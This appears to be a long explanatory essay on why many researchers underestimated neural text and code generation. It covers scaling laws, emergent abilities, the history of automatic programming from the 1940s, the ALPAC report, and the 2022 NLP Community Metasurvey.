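But a minority of a huge collection is still a lot of examples. *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (2019), published the year before Solar-Lezama's remarks, gathered about 2 million documented functions and 4 million undocumented ones from open-source projects on GitHub.

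The descriptions were also more useful than he suggested. *The Paradox of Function Header Comments* found that in the great majority of documented functions, more than half the words in the description did not appear in the function's name or list of inputs. New words are not always informative, and some comments describe an older version of the code. Still, most programmers who wrote a description were not just repeating the function's name.

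Researchers had been using docstrings to train code generators for years. *A parallel corpus of Python functions and documentation strings* (2017) offered 150,370 functions with their descriptions for this purpose. In May 2020, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more code, taking Python files from 54 million public GitHub projects to train Codex. They did this because they had noticed that GPT-3 could already write simple programs from docstrings without having been trained specifically to write code.

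Researchers later found a way to use undocumented code as well. *Code Needs Comments* (2024) describes having language models write the missing comments to create more pairs of English and code for training.

Chaudhuri's concern about precision was better founded. Codex had trouble with descriptions of long chains of operations and with applying each operation to the right variable. Chaudhuri had wanted to use a symbolic search to choose variables, among other tasks.

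Search came back in a sense, because Codex solved far more HumanEval problems when it wrote 100 programs for each and automatic tests picked out a correct one. Without the tests, a version with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 44.5% when it wrote 100 programs and submitted the one it gave the highest average probability. Chaudhuri was therefore right that a network's first answer was often not exact enough, but generating whole programs and testing them required much less special machinery than he had in mind.

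Brockschmidt's objection about weak specifications mattered less for short functions than for operating systems. The HumanEval problem about adding odd numbers gives one sentence of English and three examples. Either alone could be ambiguous, but together they leave little doubt about what the function should do. Codex had also been trained on a vast number of ordinary programs, so it could fill in details that programmers usually leave unstated.

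### Three arguments from experience

In 2017 Yudkowsky criticised three reasons that leading researchers gave for believing human-level AI was decades away: they did not know how to build it with current tools, they knew from their own work how much effort even small advances took, and they saw how stupid the AI systems they used every day were. Yudkowsky was writing about AI in general, but all three reasons also appear in doubts about neural text and code generation.

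Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky added that progress depends on the people who know most, so everyone else will see more unsolved problems than those people do.

The reception of the transformer supports this reply and extends it, because language researchers could read the solution in a published paper and still not recognise it. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas told Quanta Magazine that he had found the paper "sort of interesting" but not an immediate breakthrough. He still considers the transformer the wrong model of how language works. He said he "just didn't realize" that training it on a lot of data "could do amazing things".

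R. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, was on a research team that discussed whether to look into transformers that summer and decided they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, said the paper passed him by, and that its understated style would make its effect hard for anyone to guess. But Nazneen Rajani, a student of Mooney's, remembered that the students in his reading group thought the paper looked like a turning point.

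These are memories from years later, and people who know the outcome may remember their doubts or foresight too clearly. But Mooney's account is unusually helpful because he separates his belief that the design was wrong in principle from his assumption that such a design would not work well.

One of Yudkowsky's readers used a 20-sided die to point out a weakness in his argument. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the 1 appears, so an estimate that never changes until the last moment can be reasonable. Wright's mistake is also memorable because he was so wrong, whereas people who said "fifty years" in the 1850s were about right.

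A bare answer of "20 years" leaves out the chance that the event will happen much sooner. If the chance is one in 20 every year, as with a roll of a 20-sided die, there is a 26% chance that the event will happen within six years. Jermaine and his colleagues may well have had such a range of dates in mind, but readers of the article saw only the word "decades".

Yudkowsky answered the argument about effort by saying that tools improve. Researchers work on whatever is difficult at the time, so their work always feels difficult, whether or not a breakthrough is near. He had asked people on Twitter how many years it took for something the whole field could barely do to become something one student could do in a week, and the most common answer was five.

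That was an informal poll of people whose qualifications he did not know. But Chris Callison-Burch had a similar experience with GPT-3. He tried it on the problems his recent doctoral students had worked on, and told Quanta Magazine that he could apparently reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. This was a first impression rather than a measurement, and his students had already worked out how to tackle those problems. Even so, it shows that the time a task took with an old method can be a poor guide to how long it will take with a new one.

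Yudkowsky replied that the argument about stupidity gives no warning. Researchers who wait until a system seems intelligent in conversation before believing that one is near will not believe it until one already exists. Language models gave some warning, but it came late. Choi said the commonsense knowledge GPT-2 produced was "near zero" in quality, while GPT-3's was "about two-thirds good". OpenAI released the two models about 16 months apart.

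When someone in his group got early access to GPT-3, Potts planned to give it logic questions, watch it fail and show that it was a "party trick" based on memorised text. After several tries, he had to admit to the group that it was much more than that. He had started with the same suspicion as many other sceptics, but he tested it in a way that could prove him wrong.

A system's errors matter to anyone who has to use it today, as they did to Reiter's company in 2021. But a single count of those errors cannot show how many there will be two years later.

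### Understanding and output

Some sceptics were making a claim about understanding rather than a forecast about output. Bender and Koller argued in July 2020 that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes people use expressions for, and understanding as getting from the expression to the intent. Most intents concern something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open, and a system trained only on text has no access to the window.

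"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and, without ever seeing the islands, learns to predict what one of them will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that person's place.

The octopus can manage small talk. If the other islander describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus can answer "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages got that reply before. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

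A sceptic can accept this argument and still expect excellent output. Bender and Koller consider translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no sentences paired as translations. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, it might follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. On this view, a machine could write a good essay or a working program without understanding either. Similarly, Mooney can still think the transformer is the wrong model of language while admitting that he underestimated it.

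But Bender and Koller also made claims about output, and one of those claims failed almost at once. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals" and got answers including seven, six and ten. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, appeared in May 2020, before the conference where they presented this argument. It reported that GPT-3, a pure LM by this definition, got 100% on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition.

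The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-3 saw a few solved examples first and GPT-2 did not, but GPT-3 also showed considerable ability without them. Its successors remained unreliable for a while. Choi found in late 2023 that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication when the numbers had three or four digits. So they had not simply acquired the rules of arithmetic, but a claim that no such model could add three and five was much too strong.

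The argument about meaning also depends on the training data containing only form. Public code includes tests that specify what a program should produce for a given input, and Bender and Koller accept that a system could in principle learn something about meaning from these, though its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. Web pages also contain summaries preceded by "tl;dr", which GPT-2's developers used to make the model summarise. Whether or not this counts as understanding, ordinary text and code gave a model far more to learn from than the octopus story suggests.

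### Why the same reasoning worked better for robots

The Winograd panel's other prediction was that no robot would soon put away dishes without breaking any. It also came from seeing what machines of the time got wrong, and it held up much better than most doubts about language. In the 2016 survey, the researchers who were wrong about robotics had usually expected faster progress.

One likely reason is that robots had no equivalent of the web to learn from. People had written down billions of sentences and programs for their own purposes, but nobody had recorded the forces their fingers applied while they emptied a dishwasher. A robot company had to collect such data itself, one movement at a time. Trial and error was also less practical for robots. Codex could write 100 programs and keep the one that passed the tests, but a robot learning to handle plates can break one with each failed attempt.

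The missing parts were also more separate. A household robot needs hands, touch sensors, batteries and motors as well as good software, and better predictions do not make a motor stronger. When each part needs its own solution, multiplying the probabilities of solving each one is closer to the right calculation, and having many unsolved parts is a good reason to expect a long wait.

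## Why the effect of scale was missed

GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2, but it is more than 100 times as large and OpenAI trained it on far more text. GPT-2 could not add three and five. The increase in size and training text was enough to produce a model that Christopher Potts could not dismiss as a party trick. Few practitioners had expected size to matter so much. Performance improved along a regular curve as models grew, but most people who built language systems never trained models of that size, and few plotted how performance changed with scale.

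### A scaling law worked through

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as computation, data or model size grows. The best-known ones come from OpenAI, where Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and compared their loss. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model gives some probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over a test text. For models with plenty of data and training time, the loss followed this curve:

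$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only represent the vocabulary and word positions. The team fitted $N_c$ and $\alpha_N$ to its results and got about $8.8\times10^{13}$ and 0.076. $N_c$ depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent $\alpha_N$ determines how fast the loss falls as $N$ grows. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, whatever the model's original size.

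GPT-2, at 1.5 billion parameters, was about as large as the largest models in these experiments. For that size the formula gives

$$\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{1.5\times10^{9}}\right)^{0.076}\approx2.30$$

and for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters it gives about 1.60. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. By this formula, a model of GPT-2's size is choosing among about ten equally likely tokens on average, and a model of GPT-3's size among about five.

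The second figure is too optimistic for a real training run, because the formula assumes unlimited data, and Kaplan and colleagues guessed that their trends would break down at a loss of about 1.7. But anyone who read the paper in January 2020 could have done this calculation four months before GPT-3 appeared.

The same numbers could also have led a sensible reader to conclude that scale was a very expensive way to make slow progress. The exponent for computation was only 0.050, so doubling the computation lowered the loss by about 3%. Halving the loss would take $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much computation.

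### The evidence before 2020

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained programs to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than", using up to a billion words of text. The programs were still improving at a billion words. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) says the programs' errors appear to follow a power law.

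*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 workshop talk in which Franz Och of Google showed translation researchers a bar chart of translation quality against the number of training words. The bars kept rising, up to a system trained on well over a trillion words. A co-author who was there remembers people realising within about a minute that years of their research no longer mattered. Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google published the language model in 2007, an n-gram model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Each equal gain in translation quality had required twice as much data as the one before.

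Two years later Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, also of Google, drew the general lesson in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less, and that researchers should look for methods that learn from unlabelled text because there is so much more of it. This came fairly close to recommending pretraining, nine years before BERT.

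Later events gave experienced researchers a reason to doubt the effect of scale. Google's jump came from catching up with hardware that the field had ignored for years. After that, according to Saphra and colleagues, each further step required doubling the hardware or waiting for it to improve, so well-funded groups looked for gains elsewhere. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won the main contest for translation into English. Neural networks then replaced the n-gram systems altogether.

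Veterans of those years had seen scale produce one large improvement and then small ones that took many more resources, until a new idea did better. Training on 2 trillion tokens had improved translations but had not produced a model that could write an essay. They could easily expect the same from neural networks. But an n-gram model ignores everything outside a window of a few words, however much text it has counted, whereas a larger transformer can learn to use the whole passage.

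Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran the broadest test of the decade in 2017, using roughly 50 years of processor time. They trained networks for four kinds of task on larger and larger shares of the available data, and each time found that error fell as a power law of the amount of data. The last column of the table is calculated from their exponents.

| Task | Exponent | Error remaining after ten times the data |
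| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 49% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 74% |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 86% |

The comparison is rough because the rows measure error in different ways, but language modelling, the task GPT-3 was trained on, had the smallest exponent by a wide margin. At that exponent, halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. The best evidence available in 2017 could easily have made a careful reader more sceptical about language than about images.

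Their other main finding was that better network designs lowered the whole error curve but did not make it steeper. In models that predicted text one character at a time, a better training procedure cut the error by about 5%, slightly less than the gain from doubling the data. A researcher could spend a long time improving a design and gain only about as much as a colleague who used more data.

These curves described how error changed with data, but forecasters also needed to know how well a particular model would do. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that the earlier studies showed that a power law existed but gave no way to predict this.

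Kaplan and colleagues found that language models improved steadily with scale, in trends that ran over more than six orders of magnitude without any sign of levelling off. The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. They advised anyone with ten times the computation to make the model about five times as large and use only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to models like GPT-3. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the advice was partly wrong, because data should grow as fast as the model. Larger models did keep improving, however.

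So by January 2020 a reader could infer that bigger models would keep getting better at predicting text, and roughly how much better, without a breakthrough in design, but nobody could infer what those models would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it was still unknown whether a lower loss "translates into improvement on relevant language tasks". They suspected that smooth gains might hide large changes in ability, much as you can't tell from figures for economic growth which technologies are behind it. They also admitted that they had no solid theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to know when the laws could be trusted.

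### What small experiments could not show

A practitioner with an ordinary budget could do everything properly and still miss the effect of scale. Hestness and colleagues describe a "small data region", where a model can do no better than guess. For their image networks, this region extended to about 25 pictures of each kind of object. Someone who went from 5 pictures to 10 would have doubled the data, seen no improvement, and reasonably stopped collecting more.

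The effect of scale is also hard to see with a small model. In the same study, a speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, while one with 6 million parameters kept improving until about 860 hours. A team that could train only the smaller network would have found that more data had stopped helping, when it needed both a larger network and more data.

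Some inventions also have large benefits only in large models. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might save 10% of the computation in a run of $10^{20}$ operations but make a run of $10^{25}$ operations four times as efficient. A university group would measure only the 10% saving and probably try something else. Hestness and colleagues had been more hopeful about small tests. Different designs had the same slope in their experiments, so a design that did better on a small dataset should also do better on a large one.

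The comparison between transformers and the older LSTM networks fits Davidson's account better. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage and fell behind only on later ones. Anyone who compared the two on short sentences would have seen little advantage in the transformer, which may help explain why some language researchers were unimpressed by it in 2017.

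Large models were also hard to access. Many small academic laboratories considered BERT out of reach when Google released it, according to Saphra and colleagues, although it now runs on an ordinary laptop.

### Steady progress that looks like none

Even people who used the newest models could mistake steady progress for none, because they judged whole answers. Suppose a program is $k$ tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that the whole program is right is

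$$P=p^k$$

For a program of 100 tokens, that is 0.6% at 95% accuracy per token, 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%.

If the accuracy rises from 95% to 99% by one percentage point a year, the chance of a correct program goes from 0.6% to 1.7%, 4.8%, 13% and 37%. A programmer who tries ten programs each year will most likely see only failures for three years, perhaps one success in the fourth, and three or four in the fifth. This looks to the programmer like a breakthrough after years of stagnation, but the people who trained the model saw its accuracy rise by the same amount every year.

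At 99.9% accuracy per token, a model gets a 1,000-token program entirely right only 37% of the time. A program ten times as long needs about a tenth of the error rate to have the same chance of being right. People who worked on large programs therefore had good reason to remain unimpressed for longer than people who wrote short functions.

The percentages are only an illustration. Real mistakes are not independent, since one error can spoil everything after it. Most tasks also have many correct solutions, so a model can choose an unexpected token and still be right. But all-or-nothing marking does make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump.

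### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which means nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3's scores were close to zero for versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters and rose sharply at that size.

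Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. A long sum normally gets no credit unless every digit is right, so the program calculation applies here too. When they instead counted how many digits were wrong, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

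This explains a lot, and Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact marking could disguise gradual gains. But it is of limited help to a forecaster, who has to pick the right smooth measure in advance and know what value of it corresponds to useful work. The harsh measure is also often the one that matters, as with code that has to run. And the marking may not explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, even with a smooth measure, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a threshold.

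Large changes in ability have come with small drops in loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5, in a post that overfeed.news summarised in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76.

The loss has also stopped following its old trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the testing organisation METR that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If loss translated directly into ability, scores on broad tests should have started rising faster by about as much. They did not, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with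 OpenAI's*, and researchers disagree on why. So the measure explains many of the apparent jumps, but nobody can reliably tell from the loss alone when a particular ability will arrive.

### The people who extrapolated

Sam Bowman noticed the trend without training large models. In the BERT years he often had to check that new entries on a benchmark's leaderboard were genuine. He told Quanta Magazine that he saw every result come in, and that more and more were "old or simple ideas scaled up". The field generally assumed that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs, but Bowman began to ask what would happen if scaling continued for a few years.

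Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, saw the same thing and called it a "scaling game", but did not find it "inherently interesting". Lack of interest is a good reason for a researcher to work on something else, but it is easily mistaken for a reason to expect that scaling will stop producing improvements.

Both men were speaking years later, so statements from the time are better evidence. In December 2014 Ilya Sutskever, then at Google and later a founder of OpenAI, ended a conference talk on translation by claiming that a big dataset and a very big neural network guarantee success. He gave no date and did not define success. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012. They thought it worth preparing for systems far more capable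 than those of the day, but did not say what such systems would be able to do or when they would arrive.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which Amodei co-wrote, contains the clearest prediction: "We expect that larger language models will perform better". It came true within months, but all ten authors also worked on GPT-3, so they may already have seen signs that it was right.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, is often named alongside them. His best-known essay on the subject, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, came out just after GPT-3, so it counts as a forecast of Codex and ChatGPT but not of GPT-3 itself. He argued in it that the gains showed no sign of stopping and that most researchers were refusing to draw the obvious conclusion.

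All of these people had worked with neural networks themselves. Sutskever had helped build the image network that made deep learning famous in 2012, and Branwen had retrained GPT-2 to write poetry. Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, where, as Hestness and colleagues note, he and his co-authors measured errors falling along a power law as they added recordings. Hands-on experience did not prevent them from seeing the trend, and Amodei probably first saw it at Baidu.

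Working at large scale helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Baidu team of 2017 had plenty of computing power and plotted the curve for language itself, yet its conclusion was mainly about how much data further progress would require. Bowman had no such resources, yet he expected powerful general systems. He looked at many results in order, while most researchers were studying the latest system and its mistakes. This suggests that the method of inference mattered more than scale, since the people who did well asked how fast the errors were shrinking and what would happen if that continued.

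The people who bet on scale were also lucky, probably more than they would admit. Nobody knew before GPT-3 that a lower loss would bring so many useful abilities. Scaling up n-gram models in 2007 would have improved translations and then stalled. Geoffrey Hinton had similar faith in large networks, and his forecast about video was years too early. People who trusted scale and were wrong are less famous, so the record of those who trusted it looks better than it should.

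### What scale did not supply

Size alone did not produce the systems people now use. GPT-3 continued text, so it might respond to an instruction with more instructions. OpenAI fixed much of this by training models on examples of good answers and then on people's rankings of different answers. Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. A forecaster who considered only scale would have missed the training that turned GPT-3 into something like ChatGPT.

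Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat whatever scored well when it tried tasks, has since added even more. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the losses of four OpenAI models on OpenAI's test text and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
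| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores well below o3. Across three of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, scores also rise from 130 to 140.5 with no change in loss.

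These numbers come from an argument between two people who both believe in scaling. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

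Kaplan, the person most associated with scaling laws, also wrote that better methods, rather than more computation, have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, he still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need enormous amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, not only for a single training run.

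The effect of better methods is hard to separate from that of scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn against concluding that the design work hardly mattered, because its main value was probably in preventing the failures that appear as models grow, which made large training runs possible. Their own runs used at most $10^{19}$ operations, far too few to show that benefit.

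The objection therefore corrects the account of scale, but it does not show that the sceptics were right. Most of them did not expect instruction training or reinforcement learning to close the gap either, and both worked so well because pretraining had already produced a capable model. If anything, these additions made forecasts based on past trends too low. From April 2024, about when the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning, the best scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

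## Failed promises, fear of hype and mistaken consensus

Practitioners had good reason to be wary of claims that larger models would soon write essays and programs, because people had been making similar claims since the 1940s and most had proved wrong. By the 2010s, doubting such claims had become a professional habit, and many researchers kept it after the systems improved.

### Automatic programming since the 1940s

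Programmers once entered instructions by punching holes in paper tape. In the 1940s Saul Gorn, of the Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, wrote a paper on whether "automatic programming" was feasible, and concluded that it was. He meant a program that would punch the right holes when someone typed a short code such as CLA. Programmers now call this an assembler and no longer think of it as automatic programming.

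People later used the same name, "automatic programming", for compilers, which translate languages such as FORTRAN into instructions a machine can run. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas complained, in a passage that Loaiza and colleagues quote, that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time.

The 1980s brought fourth-generation languages, which let a user ask for a report or a set of database records without spelling out the steps, and computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which generated code from diagrams. Both were useful, but someone still had to specify the program in exact detail, even in a diagram.

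Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, made the best-known case against expecting a breakthrough. In a paper he first presented in 1986, Brooks (1987), in *No Silver Bullet*, predicted that no single development would make programming ten times as productive within a decade. He distinguished the "essence" of the work, which is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts fit together, from "accidents" such as an awkward programming language. If accidents take up a share $a$ of a programmer's time and a tool removes all of them, productivity rises by a factor of

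$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Removing half the work doubles productivity, and a tenfold gain requires removing nine-tenths of it. Brooks doubted that anywhere near nine-tenths of the work was still accidental. He thought the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

By then, people had been waiting for automatic programming for almost 40 years. Brooks knew of a few successes, such as programs that generate sorting routines, but found it hard to imagine how anyone could extend them to ordinary software.

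Brooks's ten-year forecast was correct, but his argument for it was weaker in the long run because he assumed that tools would help only with expressing a design. A model trained on millions of programs can also suggest how to organise a new one, which is part of what Brooks called the essence. His distinction still fits the fast rewrites of Bun and GitHub's agent, where the essence was settled in advance.

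### Parnas and the missile shield

Parnas also made a forecast with a deadline. In 1985 the US government was planning the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles, and its software would have had to work the first time it was used in a war. Parnas wrote that he could not build the software even with unlimited resources, and that he didn't expect 20 years of research to change that. He had considered AI and automatic programming and thought neither would help. After those 20 years, the blog Wordyard (2007) concluded that he had been right.

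John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, disagreed with the critics. Citing 30 years of experience, he wrote that they had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure" (McCarthy, 1985). Parnas also appealed to his experience, telling readers "I am not a modest man", so experience alone could not settle the question.

But Parnas had experience of something much closer to the task. In 1977 the US Navy asked him to rebuild one of its programs using the best methods academics recommended. He expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going eight years later.

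Parnas's view of AI came mostly from rule-based programs, which programmers build by asking human experts how they solve a problem and turning the answers into rules. He found that such rules were inconsistent and incomplete, and that the programs handled the obvious cases but often failed on others. This criticism was fair, but it had little bearing on neural networks that learn from examples, because nobody writes their rules.

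### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal". American agencies then put millions of dollars into machine translation. In 1964, they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, to tell them whether the money was well spent.

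ALPAC (1966) illustrated the state of the art with four newer systems' translations of a Russian text about space biology. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The committee found the sentences from 1954 more readable, and called such early demonstrations "deceptively encouraging" because they had used simple or selected text. It saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation.

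Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a history of the report, agrees that the translations were poor but calls the comparison with the 1954 program a major flaw. That program could handle only a restricted set of sentences, whereas the newer systems had to translate general text that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still prototypes. Hutchins also thinks that US research on machine translation had cost about $12–13 million, not the $20 million usually quoted from the report.

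The committee thought a sudden success very unlikely but did not rule it out. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would become feasible some day, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would acquire the necessary knowledge. This was probably the best forecast in the report, because Yngve did not treat his uncertainty about the date as evidence that it was far off.

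According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and interest in machine translation became "almost shameful". Nelson (1967), writing in Science, thought the committee might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". A few projects survived into the 1970s. The committee's pessimism therefore partly caused the slow progress of those decades, so the slow progress was weaker evidence that the committee was right than it seemed.

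John Pierce, the committee's chairman, did recommend paying for research on language and computers on a reasonably large scale. He said that small experiments had been "seriously deceptive", and that researchers could tackle the real problems only with a big enough grammar, dictionary and collection of text. He was warning about impressive demonstrations, but the later history of scaling showed that small experiments can also make a method look worse than it is.

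### What the record of failure supported

People who doubted announcements of this kind were usually right. In 1985, enthusiasts for expert systems, the rule-based programs that Parnas disliked, kept citing one success, a program that chose the components for VAX computers. Parnas had read that this program was now a "maintenance nightmare". Nearly three decades later, Geoffrey Hinton hoped that systems would be able to tell the story of a video within five years, which was also too optimistic.

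The rule of succession is a crude way to turn such a record into a probability. It assumes that the chance of success is the same every year, and that at the start any value for that chance was equally likely. After $n$ years without success, the probability of a success in the next $k$ years is

$$\frac{k}{n+k+1}$$

By 2016 people had waited about 70 years for a computer to write ordinary programs from a description of the problem. Given that record, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success at 10/81, or 12%, within the next ten years and at 50% within the next 71. A practitioner who answered "decades" was therefore using the record sensibly, but a 12% chance was too high to justify certainty that it would not happen within ten years.

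Nothing in the record pointed to a change in method. By 2020 the wait had lasted 74 years, and the ten-year probability had fallen from 12.3% to 11.8%, although the transformer, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had all appeared in between. The rule is based on the number of years of failure and doesn't account for what people tried in those years. Most of the earlier attempts had relied on hand-written rules, exact specifications or a search through possible programs, so their failure was only weak evidence about a network trained on a large share of the web.

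The record of automatic programming also looked worse than it was, because people stopped counting its successes. Compilers were automatic programming by the standards of the 1940s, and Brooks reported that most observers credited high-level languages with making programmers at least five times as productive. But once programmers had compilers, they used "automatic programming" to mean whatever computers still could not do.

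### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which a team at the University of Washington, New York University and Johns Hopkins ran in May and June 2022, about two years after GPT-3 and five months before ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with 32 controversial statements and estimated what percentage of their colleagues would agree.

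The survey had 480 respondents, but the published results cover only the 327 who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They made up about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who met that condition. Nearly three-quarters worked in universities, and Americans were heavily overrepresented.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
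| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | 12 to 19 points too low |
| Some important problems will require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts | 51% | 12 to 19 points too low |
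| Recent linguistics or cognitive science will clearly have inspired one or more of the top five systems by citations in 2030 | 61% | 12 to 19 points too low |

The 30-point error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Sceptics outnumbered believers by almost five to one, but the average respondent thought the field was nearly evenly split. A researcher who doubted scaling could therefore feel they were resisting a fashion when most of their colleagues shared their doubts. The error also counts against the idea that researchers doubted scaling merely to fit in, since they did not know how common their view was.

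People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near 50%, and so overestimate how common rare opinions are. This may explain part of the error about scaling. But half of the respondents thought linguistic structure would be necessary, so guesses near 50% would have been accurate for that statement, and the actual guesses were at least 12 points too low. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion had given a false impression of what the field believed. Twitter may have contributed, since 37% of respondents had heard about the survey there.

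More confident people did not guess more accurately. Those who were "completely confident" in their guesses were off by an average of 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only "slightly confident".

The statement that 17% agreed with allowed for all the computing power and data that might exist this century, but no new techniques, and it covered practically every important problem. Someone could have predicted ChatGPT and still disagreed with it, so the 17% is not the share of researchers who expected rapid progress. In fact, 57% considered recent large models a significant step towards artificial general intelligence.

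The results on linguistic structure are more revealing, because half the field still expected to need such structure even though the best systems of 2022 did without it. Later models cannot strictly refute this view, because the statement has no deadline and would be true if even one important problem required linguistic structure. Michael and colleagues were surprised that so many people agreed with the statement about 2030, since even the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to meet its condition.

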